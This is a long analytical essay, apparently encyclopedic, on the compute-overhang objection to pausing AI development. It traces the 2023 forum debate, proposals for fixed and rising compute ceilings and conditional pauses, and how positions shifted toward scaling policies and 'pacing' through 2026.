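Stein-Perlman partly agreed with this. In his comments on Belrose's essay, he called a sudden reversal "a major risk from a pause". Even a halt meant to last could therefore end early and abruptly, because a government that feared losing its lead would have a strong reason to drop the rules. Leaving out an end date, as Colbourn said a serious pause would, does not remove this risk, because a law lasts only as long as governments are willing to keep it.

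Stein-Perlman thought governments could push the deadline back. The United States and its allies could slow their rivals by restricting chip exports. He also expected foreign laboratories to slow down somewhat by themselves, because they relied on research and models that American laboratories shared. He wrote that he wished people knew how long China, for example, would need to catch up, since the time gained depended on this. The designs he suggested to Belrose were meant to make evasion of the limit or a sudden repeal less likely.

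### A high ceiling

Stein-Perlman's first suggestion was to set the limit far above the models of 2023. For illustration, he supposed that a laboratory either has "powerful AI" or doesn't, and that without a pause somebody would build it in 2030 with a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold every year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, it would reach that level around 2030.

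In this example, a compute ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, far below GPT-4, would have several of the faults on Belrose's list. Developers could evade it, and other countries could overtake those that obeyed it. A ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP would let laboratories increase their training compute fivefold a year for almost four years, then stop them at a hundredth of the compute they needed to reach powerful AI. They would still reach it, but later, by finding better methods and using more computing power to run the models they had. Stein-Perlman mostly agreed with Belrose that pauses with low ceilings were misguided, and concluded that a pause should have a high one.

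This design is attractive because nobody has to lift the ceiling before powerful AI arrives. Stein-Perlman told Belrose that governments could sustain some pauses "through AGI", so the overhang would not be a problem. The delay could still be substantial. Researchers would need about five years to make up the hundredfold shortfall if they relied on better training methods alone and improved them at the rate Barnett cited for computer vision.

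The same ceiling looks less safe after powerful AI arrives, when the temptation to remove it would be greatest. The AI's owner, or a government that wanted to overtake the owner, could break or repeal the ceiling and train a model at least a hundred times larger. Altman and Alexander had worried about this period, when AI goes from somewhat smarter than people to much smarter.

A high ceiling might also be easy to evade. Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter on the essay, suggested that a developer could train a hundred specialised models of 10²⁸ FLOP each and link them in one data centre, using 10³⁰ FLOP in total. Colbourn proposed allowing each developer perhaps one run a year close to the limit, with audits to catch anybody who used shell companies. Monroe expected governments to say they were complying but never inspect their own secret laboratories. Another commenter answered that a treaty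 could give international inspectors full access, as happens with nuclear facilities. It is doubtful whether Monroe's linked models would amount to one powerful system, but his example shows that limiting single runs does not limit everything a developer can build.

The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether powerful AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP. If it needs only 10²⁷, a ceiling of 10²⁸ would not limit training until after powerful AI could be built. Stein-Perlman acknowledged this and suggested a ceiling that started around 10²⁶ FLOP and doubled every year, as one policy that would be more robust to mistakes.

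### Ceilings that rise

A similar idea had appeared on 30 March 2023, about a week after the date on the open letter. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed a single number for everybody to aim at, modelled on the climate movement's 2°C target. From 2020 to 2050, the world would keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. At that rate, training compute doubles every 18 months and grows a millionfold in thirty years.

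Training compute had already grown faster than Nardo's proposed limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The LessWrong discussion of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* describes the limit as "an effective moratorium until 2029" because GPT-4 had overshot it. The limit allowed about 63-fold growth over the nine years to 2029, and laboratories had used that up by early 2023. Nardo's gradual limit would therefore have started with a six-year halt, during which chips would have kept improving.

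One reader thought that a limit on training compute would have to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, or there would be a "constant large compute overhang". The reader reasoned that training had used a small share of the world's computing power and was moving to a much larger share. If governments let training compute grow only as fast as computing in general, the share would stay small, and someone could always rush ahead by using more of the available computing power. If they set no limit, the gap between the computing power used and the amount available would close quickly, but laboratories might rush into dangerous capabilities. The reader preferred to slow the growth while still closing the gap.

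Nardo's target would let training compute double every eighteen months, slightly faster than the two-year doubling of computing power under Moore's law, so a tenfold gap would take about twenty years to close. At Belrose's rate of 2.5 years per doubling of computing power, it would take about 12.5 years. Another participant doubted that governments should insist on closing the gap, arguing that the compute needed for AI that transforms society might not be far above what laboratories already used, and that stopping defectors from exploiting an overhang could be easier than solving alignment very quickly.

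Another commenter proposed limiting scores on a set of standard capability tests rather than training compute. No developer could raise the average score by more than a certain percentage each year. This limit would cover better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But the commenter wanted to enforce it partly by having journals refuse papers that reported larger gains, and a laboratory could respond by keeping its gains secret. Those gains would be an overhang that outsiders could not measure, and the laboratory could release them when the rule ended.

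### Fivefold growth under a doubling ceiling

A calculation shows how much difference a rising limit makes. Suppose that the largest training run at the start is GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that without a limit it would grow fivefold every year. Stein-Perlman's ceiling starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and doubles every year:

largest run without a limit after t years = 2 × 10²⁵ × 5^t

largest run the ceiling allows after t years = 10²⁶ × 2^t

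The unrestricted run would reach the ceiling when 2.5^t = 5, after about 1.8 years. From then on, the ceiling holds laboratories back, and the ratio of the unrestricted run to the largest legal one grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The last two columns of the table show this ratio.

| Years | No limit (FLOP) | Doubling ceiling (FLOP) | Gap, doubling ceiling | Gap, ceiling fixed at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
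| 1 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | none | none |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.8 | 125 |
| 5 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | about 20 | 625 |

After five years, a sudden repeal would open a gap of about 20 times under the doubling ceiling and 625 times under the fixed one. These figures are illustrative, and neither Stein-Perlman nor Belrose published them. The calculation assumes that unrestricted growth would continue at a constant rate, that every developer obeys the ceiling, and that budgets, data centres and chip production keep growing as if no ceiling existed. It also assumes that laboratories could catch up completely, as in the more alarming of Stein-Perlman's two models, and it ignores improvements in algorithms.

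The size of the gaps depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At the roughly fourfold annual growth given in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the gaps after five years would fall to about 6 and 205 times. At the 3.55-fold growth calculated in *Slowdown After 2028*, they would be about 3.5 and 113 times. *Slowdown After 2028* also allows a rough comparison with what happened. It estimates that the leading models trained in 2024 may have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when a ceiling that had started in September 2023 would have been around 2 × 10²⁶. It projects that in 2026 one data-centre site in Abilene will be capable of a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times what the ceiling would have allowed by then.

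The assumption about budgets is the least realistic. If GPT-4's run cost $40 million, as Epoch AI estimated, and chips become four times cheaper in five years, at Belrose's rate, the largest run in the fifth year would cost $50 million under the fixed ceiling and $1.6 billion under the doubling ceiling. With no ceiling, it would cost about $31 billion. A laboratory that had never been allowed to spend more than $200 million on a run would need that $31 billion, and the chips, to make the 625-fold jump. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so the laboratory could not make the jump on the day the ceiling ended unless it had already built one for other purposes.

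Under the fixed ceiling, cheaper chips alone would give a laboratory with a constant $200 million budget a fourfold jump in training compute after five years. Under the doubling ceiling there would be no jump, because the legal limit would rise faster than the amount of compute the budget could buy. A ceiling that doubles every year would therefore prevent the hardware overhang, the part Belrose emphasised. The remaining gap depends on money that laboratories would be willing to spend on larger runs but could not yet legally use for them.

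The example also quantifies Belrose's point that a phase-out cannot fully remove the overhang. To return to the old path over the next five years, training runs would have to grow about ninefold a year after the doubling ceiling and eighteenfold after the fixed one, instead of the usual fivefold. If governments spread the return over ten years, the rates would fall to about 6.7-fold and 9.5-fold a year. Both are still faster than normal, but researchers would get to study models of intermediate size, a chance Belrose feared they would lose.

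Governments could also let the ceiling keep doubling without ever returning to the old path. Growth in training runs would then never speed up, but the gap between the ceiling and the old path would keep widening, and a sudden repeal or a defector could exploit it. A rising ceiling therefore does little to protect against the political collapse that Belrose predicted, beyond making the resulting jump smaller.

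Raising the limit also conflicts with Colbourn's wish to lower it as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved as fast as in computer vision, a limit that doubled every year would let models improve as though training compute were growing about fivefold a year with unchanged methods. People who think researchers need a real halt would not call that a pause. Lowering the limit would hold capabilities back more firmly, but it would widen the gap between what laboratories could train and what they were allowed to train.

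### Waiting for evidence of danger

The anonymous researcher preferred a conditional pause, which begins only when a model shows a dangerous ability. For example, developers would have to stop if a model could do 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and operate without human help, with 80% reliability on each. They could continue once they had enough evidence that the danger would not arise. AI companies later wrote similar conditions into their own policies. Alexander's "surgical pause" would also come as late as possible.

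Until a model meets the condition, laboratories train whatever they can afford, so the pause adds nothing to the overhang. Researchers can also study stronger models before the pause begins. The researcher expected more support for such a rule because most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and because the rule doesn't stop anything laboratories are already doing. As evidence of danger became clearer, governments might agree to a longer pause than they would have accepted in 2023.

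The researcher counted overhang among the main objections to a conditional pause but thought it less serious than continuing with a model that looked very dangerous. The researcher also thought the objection would be weaker than in 2023, because progress would be slower by the time the pause began. That is plausible if laboratories are by then spending close to the most they can, as in Gloor's account of the ramp-up phase. If they are not, the timing makes the overhang worse, because a conditional pause starts when models are already close to dangerous, and any jump in capabilities at its end takes laboratories straight into the range that most needs study.

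Manheim did not object to adding conditions, but he worried about the delay. Treaties take years to negotiate, and he thought the remaining warning signs were less than two years away. He had proposed a pause that would start in about two years and last until there was a treaty, so a conditional rule might stop laboratories sooner than his own plan would. Either way, governments would need the agreement and a way to inspect before a model met the condition.

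A conditional pause has a clearer ending than the letter's six-month pause, because a developer may resume when it can show that the danger is under control. Governments could also clear developers one at a time, so they would not all resume on the same day. But Barnett's doubt about proving safety applies here too. If the standard is strict proof, the pause may last for decades while the overhang grows. A weaker standard would let developers resume sooner, but with less assurance that the next, much larger model will behave like the one they tested.

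## How the September 2023 debate was judged

Scott Alexander wrote the debate's conclusion, as West had announced. He published it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and it appeared on the forum on 10 October 2023. He gave overhang as a main reason against the pause the open letter had asked for, but hardly mentioned it when he assessed the alternatives.

### Five kinds of pause

Alexander found some agreement about what a working pause would require. Governments would ban frontier models, for instance those trained with more compute than GPT-4. They would monitor advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement. The participants disagreed about whether this could work, whether it would be good, and when it should start and end. In Astral Codex Ten, he sorted their answers into five positions:

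- A simple pause stops the companies for six months, or perhaps longer, starting now.
- A surgical pause comes just before dangerous AI and lasts no longer than the leader's head start.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency that checks new frontier models.
- A total stop bans frontier models altogether, because they might fool a regulator or be too dangerous even to test.
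- No pause leaves progress at its current rate.

To explain the surgical pause, Alexander supposed that the West was about to create dangerous AI and China was two years behind. The right pause would then last 1.9999 years, ending just before China caught up. A single leading laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement, though agreement would let it pause for longer. He admitted that laboratories might not know how close they were to dangerous AI or how large their lead was.

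He expected a regulatory pause to err on the side of caution. He wrote that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prevented major accidents since 1975 largely by preventing new plants. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 makes this a doubtful example, but he made the same point about drug approval and house building in San Francisco. He thought someone who feared extinction might reasonably accept that much obstruction.

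### Alexander's case against six months

Alexander first argued that the simple pause would be useless, because most people expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway. He also thought it would do harm, partly because careful companies and countries would lose ground to rivals that kept going, and partly because of overhang. A pause might slow research on algorithms very slightly, but it would not slow hardware progress at all. Six months of gradual progress would therefore become "one giant jump" when all the companies rushed to use the better chips. He considered the extra time for alignment research and political preparation a real benefit, but thought this kind of pause would use it badly.

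These reasons are hard to reconcile. A pause creates an overhang only to the extent that it delays training runs. If no company was going to train a larger model within six months, the pause would delay none, and the next models would appear when they would have anyway. Alexander did not estimate the size of the jump either, and Belrose's rate implies a 15% gain from cheaper chips, which is hardly giant.

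Many of the participants had signed the open letter, but the organisers could not find one to argue for the simple pause. Alexander called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed because they supported one of the positions it combined. The lack of a defender is weak evidence that the overhang objection had persuaded anybody, because people who thought six months useless or wanted a much longer halt would also have declined to defend the pause.

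Alexander did not raise the overhang objection to the surgical pause, although it applies there too. At Belrose's rate, a fixed budget would buy about 74% more computation after two years, and companies would resume development at the threshold of dangerous AI. But researchers would spend the pause studying much stronger models than GPT-4, which partly answers Belrose's complaint about the quality of alignment research.

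In February he had been sceptical of overhang as a reason for OpenAI to hurry. He could consistently use it against a short halt in October, since an argument can be too weak to justify speeding up and still count against stopping for six months. But the mechanism he worried about had changed, from mainly undiscovered algorithms to chips.

He concluded that he would consider trying a regulatory or surgical pause. He wanted a strong one if its supporters could get several countries to cooperate, and otherwise a weaker one that would not let hostile countries get ahead. He did not entirely trust governments to handle this correctly. He answered the argument that China would never agree by saying that governments could start negotiating and sign only if enough others did.

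Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he also thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century. That made him wary of stopping AI for good, but he thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI go much better without adding too much to the risk of social collapse. He thought overhang counted against one pause design, but he remained open to others.

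### Replies to his summary

In an email Alexander printed, Holly Elmore complained that he had followed opponents of a pause too closely in separating a simple pause from one tied to regulation. She said most pause campaigners, including herself and PauseAI, wanted a long pause that would give alignment research time to succeed or governments time to make effective rules. If alignment turned out to be impossible, the pause would at least keep people from dying in the meantime. She wanted Alexander to take that possibility more seriously, and thought he had treated AI development too much as the default.

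Elmore was right that Alexander's case against a six-month pause does not apply to what most campaigners wanted. But a long pause allows a larger overhang to build up, so her correction changes the objection but does not remove it. Her plan works only if the pause lasts until researchers know how to control the next systems or regulators can keep dangerous ones from being built. Alexander had good reason to treat the short pause separately, because the letter had asked for at least six months.

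Zach Stein-Perlman also wrote by email that his worry about a sudden reversal applied to pauses meant to last through AGI. If the United States ended such a pause early because China was catching up, AI labs could exploit the overhang after all.

Matthew Barnett objected to Alexander's comparison between an AI ban and California's near-ban on house building. He wrote that a ban on AI cannot have exceptions, because it fails if somebody can train the system in Switzerland. Alexander answered that he did not expect a pause to last for decades but could not rule it out. Regulation might slow chips and algorithms so much that training AI on a laptop never became possible, in which case very little overhang would build up. His assumption that a pause would not slow hardware at all is reasonable for six months, but by his own account it may be wrong for a pause of several decades.

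### Who changed their minds

Chris Leong came closest to saying that the overhang objection had changed his view. In a comment on Belrose's essay, he wrote that it had "definitely" made him more pessimistic about a pause. He no longer knew how much extra time a pause would gain, or how much "crunch time" would be lost. He also thought the details were tricky and that developers would have an incentive to work around the limits. He did not say that he expected a large jump, and he still rejected Belrose's claim that alignment was clearly going well.

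Arthur Conmy also felt "noticeably more pessimistic about a pause going well" after reading the essay, but did not say which of the pause's downsides had persuaded him. He found the essay's case for optimism about alignment much weaker, because he thought success with systems less capable than people was limited evidence about systems more capable than people.

Nick Laing, who introduced himself as "a non-AI guy", asked whether a global halt to capabilities research wouldn't just be free extra time. Stein-Perlman answered that free time is good, but that people should avoid gaining it in ways that leave them less time with more powerful systems. Laing then said he somewhat understood overhang as an argument against a pause, but could not see how it related to alignment research. Belrose had connected the two in her argument about feedback from successive models.

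David Manheim gave the fullest account of what had changed his mind, in "How could a moratorium fail?", which he posted on 22 September. Alexander quoted the post at length. Gerald Monroe had convinced Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued by analogy with nuclear weapons, but not that it was practically impossible. Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Barnett had also persuaded him that governments were more likely than he had thought to adopt a naive pause of fixed length, and he agreed with Barnett about how bad this might be.

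None of the concessions Alexander quoted mentions overhang, but one is relevant to it. On 19 September, Manheim agreed with Belrose that ending a pause suddenly would make a fast takeoff more likely, but he set the point aside because nobody was advocating a sudden end. Three days later, he found a fixed-length pause more plausible than before. That kind of pause is the most likely to end suddenly, which he had agreed was dangerous. He did not draw this conclusion himself.

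Manheim also credited Belrose with convincing him that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. He observed that people who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, while most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If so, opinions about a pause depended more on how hard people thought alignment was than on what they expected from chips. Steven Byrnes was an exception, because he wanted more time for alignment but was weakly against a pause.

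In *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered a ban on larger models that was weakly enforced at first and did nothing to slow chip production or improvements in algorithms. He wrote that he would still be hopeful about later progress on enforcement and safety, because the ban would signal internationally how serious the threat was, but he had very low confidence in this view. He separately considered a pause by executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn. Karnofsky accepted Belrose's premise that chips would keep improving, but expected a political benefit that she had left out.

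### How people received the replies

Stein-Perlman wrote most of the replies to the overhang objection. Belrose answered his question about whether overhang was her real reason, but she does not seem to have replied to his comments on the size of the jump or on compute ceilings.

| Reply | Who made it | Who took it up or rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| The jump would be small | Stein-Perlman | Belrose gave no direct answer; Alexander still described a giant jump |
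| The pause would not end suddenly | Manheim, Colbourn | Belrose doubted that Manheim's plan would get enough international backing; Stein-Perlman called a sudden reversal a major risk |
| The ceiling should be high, or rise every year | Stein-Perlman | Monroe thought developers could get round a high ceiling; Colbourn wanted the limit to fall; Belrose gave no direct answer |
| Extra time is worth a small jump | Stein-Perlman; Malde stressed time for governance | Belrose expected the added danger to outweigh any gain for alignment research; Leong was unsure |

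Alexander said he had tried to include Stein-Perlman's technical points in his account of the surgical pause. That account covers when to pause and for how long, but not how large a model the rules should allow. Readers who knew the debate only from his summary would have learned of the overhang objection but not of the most specific proposal for reducing the overhang, a ceiling that doubles every year. Nobody in the discussion under Belrose's essay said the replies had persuaded them to drop the objection.

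### Votes and comments

The forum's index, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, lists points and comments for each essay. As of August 2026, Elmore's essay in favour of campaigning to the public had 263 points and Belrose's had 141. Thomas Larsen's policy proposals had 121, the anonymous researcher's case for conditional pauses had 100, Barnett's essay on an indefinite pause had 90 and Manheim's opening essay had 73. Belrose's essay had the most comments, at 167, compared with 73 for Barnett's, 58 for Elmore's and 10 for Manheim's.

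These numbers show which essays drew attention, but not that readers sided with Elmore against Belrose. Thomas Kwa said he had upvoted Belrose's essay although he disagreed with some of it, because he found her views valuable and underappreciated. Another reader, JWS, asked why people were downvoting it when the forum had separate votes for disagreement. The totals also include votes cast long after the debate. Elmore's essay had gained five points since *AI Pause Debate (2023)* listed it in May 2025.

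Even a count of agreement would be hard to interpret. Manheim (2023) warned in *What's in a Pause?* that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little when the policy has no details. Readers might have agreed with Belrose because they feared global tyranny, without being persuaded by her argument about chips.

Objections add to a comment count just as endorsements do, and many of the comments under Belrose's essay were about other matters. The two highest-scoring comments, with 71 points each, were Manheim's charge that she had attacked a straw man and Daniel Filan's correction of her account of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Stein-Perlman's comment on the size and badness of the jump had 17 points, while his question about her real reason had 44. He regretted that the question had risen to the top because he thought discussing the arguments themselves was more productive. Conmy's statement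 that he had become more pessimistic had two points.

The debate also took place in a small, self-selected community. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, according to Alexander, so the debate provides little evidence of how the objection would fare among people who do not. The participants engaged little with one another, so they had few occasions to concede a point in public. Nobody seems to have polled them before and after the debate. Manheim published a list of what had changed his mind, but others may have changed theirs without saying so.

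## How positions changed from 2024 to 2026

### From a pause to conditional promises

In October 2023, some alignment researchers were promoting a different proposal, the responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, an AI company states which model abilities would make it stop training or releasing stronger models, and which safeguards would let it continue. This turns the conditional pause from the September debate into a company's promise. Anthropic published the first such policy.

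Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, called such policies "pauses done right", though he did not cite overhang as a reason. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. He thought companies would accept a concrete policy more readily than a vague demand, and would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He added that governments could later turn the companies' promises into law.

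Holden Karnofsky used the objection that month in "We're Not Ready", without using the word "overhang". His ideal was a global pause that also stopped work on better algorithms and the production of chips for large training runs. He feared that campaigning for it would instead produce a partial pause, such as a temporary ban on large runs that did not restrict algorithm research or chip production. He wrote that ending such a ban might lead to progress "much faster than the default" and a more intense international race.

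But Karnofsky supported scaling policies for a different reason, hoping that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on conditions for stopping. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader doubted that the public would accept his ideal pause, because stopping chip development for more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC.

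Hubinger's critics worried about competition. One argued that the pressure that made a company race would also push it to resume quickly if it paused alone. Another pointed out that Anthropic's policy already let the company break its commitments if it feared losing to a less careful rival.

In February 2026, Anthropic made competition a much more prominent exception. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the third version of the policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition resembles Alexander's surgical pause, which lasts no longer than the leader's lead. The change reflects a different view of pausing unilaterally, and there is no sign that overhang influenced it.

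In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause. His letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge and similar promises OpenAI and Meta had made in 2025. Sanders did not mention that Anthropic had since withdrawn its pledge.

### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In early 2024, Altman was promoting a plan to expand the world's supply of AI chips, reportedly for as much as $7 trillion. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, reported that Altman told sceptics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why it would fail. Lovely objected that Altman was proposing to create far more compute when, a year earlier, he had wanted AGI soon partly because there would be less of a compute overhang.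 Another critic thought the plan invalidated the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy.

A commenter called Logan defended Altman under the LessWrong copy of Lovely's article. This was apparently the same Logan who later predicted a 32,000-fold jump in a discussion of RobertM's post. Logan argued that chips would get cheaper whatever anyone did, so holding back other kinds of progress would only lead to a period of rapid catching up. Logan also thought it would be dangerous to have an "advanced fab" overhang, in which people could build advanced chip factories but had not, and concluded that pushing all technology forward made the world safer.

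Another participant answered with two thought experiments. In the first, all the technical progress of the next century happens overnight. People have extremely powerful AGI the next day, which is about as fast as a takeoff can be, so speeding everything up does not always slow takeoff. In the second, everybody on Earth hibernates for twenty years and then carries on where they stopped. Takeoff is exactly as fast as it would have been, so delay does not always speed it up. The effect depends on which input holds AI back. Somebody who wants a slow takeoff should advance everything except that input, and most people who expected AGI to come from existing methods thought that input was chips.

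Logan then admitted to perhaps getting "carried away" with the idea of an overhang in everything. But Logan still objected to a pause and still thought that capping training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade or more would make it easy for a rogue actor to suddenly build a much more powerful AI than anyone else's.

An engineer who worked on AI chips offered a better defence of Altman's plan to buy $7 trillion of chips. If investors ignored AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper, the engineer argued, the same chips would cost about $27 billion, and whoever first tried to train a large model could make an enormous leap. If each new chip instead went straight into an AI data centre, developers would see what slightly larger systems did before they built the next ones. The engineer added that these chips would be specialised for current kinds of model, so a very different and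 more dangerous system might not run well on them.

This answers Lovely only if "overhang" means unused room for larger training runs. OpenAI leaves little such room if it uses its chips as fast as it gets them. But Altman's 2023 argument also relied on a shortage of chips to slow progress after the first AGI, and building more chip factories would ease that shortage. So the charge of inconsistency is largely fair, but it does not show that overhang is a bad objection to a pause.

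Lovely later wrote that the article had aged well, citing up to $1.5 trillion of computing deals that OpenAI had secured in 2025. OpenAI also began designing chips, and in June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described a cycle in which better hardware improves products, which increase demand and help OpenAI improve the hardware again. Altman does not seem to have withdrawn his 2023 argument or reconciled it with these plans.

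### How many copies could run

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, which the LessWrong user devrandom posted in April 2024, is about running many copies of a finished model, not about the end of a pause. devrandom started from Llama 3, a model that Meta had trained on about 24,000 GPUs. One GPU could produce about 2,000 tokens a second, and each copy was assumed to need 40:

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

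Readers of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* disagreed over whether the figure was too low or too high. One thought that larger models would raise it, because developers train them on more text, which increases the compute needed for training but not for running each copy. Another argued that memory would limit the number of copies long before processing power did, since every copy needs its own working memory. This reader estimated that a million copies of a 100-trillion-parameter model could need about ten million GPUs, even if each copy's working memory was only 1% of the model's size.

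Then OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before answering and so need much more computing power per question. In a comment that apparently refers to the April post, devrandom called the scenario less likely because the first AGI might be expensive to run, which "would mean much less overhang" (*All of devrandom's Comments + Replies*). *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) reached a similar view, and put the cost of running o3, one of these models, at about $3,000 for a single task on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

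The relief could be short-lived, though, because the same article estimated that running costs fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years. Developers would also see the cost fall gradually, with or without a pause on training. devrandom's retreat is one of the few documented changes of mind about overhang in these years, but it concerns copies of a finished model and has no bearing on whether to pause.

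### Elmore's answer and a quieter argument

In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, the interviewer called overhang the most common objection to pausing. Elmore thought the objection overblown but found a useful point in it. If laboratories stop just short of a dangerous model, somebody with spare chips and a slightly better algorithm may be able to build that model during the pause. She concluded that governments should pause early and leave a margin, whereas Belrose had used overhang to argue against a pause.

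Elmore argued against expecting a large jump, giving the chip-demand argument and citing AI Impacts' search for precedents. The interviewer suggested that researchers would keep improving algorithms because they have so many uses, and Elmore admitted that she did not know how widely useful they were.

Her strongest reply was that people who raise the objection assume nothing else would happen during the pause. Researchers could work on safety, governments could pass laws, and everyone could look for a way to make the pause permanent if necessary. Malde had made a similar point in 2023.

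Elmore thought that even a century-long pause might be wise, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption for general hardware work in PauseAI's proposal. At Belrose's rate, the computing power that a dollar buys would grow about a trillionfold in a century. That rate is unlikely to last so long, but a pause of this length would clearly need either a collapse in chip development or restrictions on hardware. Elmore was open to such restrictions.

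When RobertM finally published *Against “argument from overhang risk”* in 2024, he noted that people had been discussing the risk less, but he still broadly endorsed his criticism of the objection. He did not explain why discussion had declined. The objectors may have had less reason to speak once a pause seemed unlikely.

Some of the LessWrong users who later asked people to stop appealing to overhang still gave it some weight. One called it a "footnote", a reason to check the numbers in a particular proposal. Another thought it still mattered if governments paused only after AI had caused mass unemployment. By then, AI might be close to automating AI research, and even a small saving in compute could make the pause unworkable.

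The first user replied that this scenario requires several things to go wrong together. Unemployment would have to be by far the most likely cause of a pause, and AI capable of causing it would have to be very close to automating research. The pause would also have to last long enough for chips to pile up, yet fail before researchers made much progress on safety. Both users thought the last conditions were less likely than the first, but they disagreed about how likely the first were. By then, they were treating overhang as a danger of badly timed pauses.

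### Pacing in place of pausing

In 2026, Alexander published "Every Debate on Pausing AI", an imaginary dialogue. A supporter of a pause keeps explaining that he wants a mutual pause with China, while his opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one. The first worries the supporter names are that China might refuse or cheat in secret. In 2023, Alexander had given overhang as a main reason against a six-month pause. But even then he had favoured a strong pause if several countries cooperated, so the dialogue is not evidence that he had changed either position.

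His readers discussed chips mainly in terms of rivalry with China. One wrote that a pause would let China catch up unless it also stopped the construction of chip factories and research into better ones. Like Belrose, this reader assumed that hardware would keep improving, but feared that America would lose its lead. Another expected American companies to find more uses for existing models and so keep outspending China on computing.

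The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for preparations to slow AI development later if necessary. Its signatories included staff of leading AI companies. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's".

Some signatories feared that a jump would come even without a pause. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quoted, expected companies to automate all of AI research soon. He argued that human limitations had so far left researchers some time to study each model before the next one arrived. Once AI systems did the research, he expected at least as much progress every 24 hours as there had been from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, compared with every three to six months before. He wanted companies to agree on artificial delays between large steps. He also noted that recent advances had come mostly from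 older data centres, and that far more computing power was about to become available.

Hammond's timing was highly speculative. He drew a straight line through the dates of past releases, which implied a new leading model every day by January 2027, and he himself doubted that daily releases made sense. But if he was right that releases would become more frequent, Belrose's argument about feedback would favour pacing, because automated research would leave people too little time with each generation of models unless somebody slowed it down.

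Opponents of the letter made other arguments. Hammond replied to people who thought coordinated pacing threatened a liberal society, and Mowshowitz wrote that critics disliked putting any group in charge of the pace. He listed three standard objections to a full pause: that coordination is impossible, the benefits of AI are too great to delay, and AI will not become powerful enough to need one. He left out overhang, which he had counted among the reasonable objections in 2023, but did not say he had rejected it. He did not yet think a full pause was warranted, though he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

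Mowshowitz was attracted to a pacing proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would reserve a minimum share of compute for alignment and safety research. The reserved chips would be in use throughout, but a company could switch them to capabilities work as soon as the rule ended, so the rule would still leave some capacity for faster progress unused. It would therefore need to be ended as carefully as a ceiling on training runs, even though it stops nobody from training.

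Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). This was a considerable change of emphasis for Amodei, though not a call to stop. When scaling policies were new, a critic had complained that he used them to present a moratorium as the extreme version of an extreme position. Altman agreed with Amodei's call. He had already written in 2023 that laboratories would need to slow down at critical junctures, so his support for pacing was consistent with his original overhang argument.

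### An advocate grows warier

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, posted on LessWrong in August 2026, recounts how an advocate of a pause became more cautious about the idea after talking to antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. antra argued that cheating would bring enormous rewards, that AI is useful even to people who hide it, and that no government could regulate training for more than three or four years before somebody defected. antra also thought politics would make it almost impossible to lift a pause, which is closer to Barnett's forecast than to Belrose's. The advocate still wanted to keep a pause available, with the rules drafted in advance.

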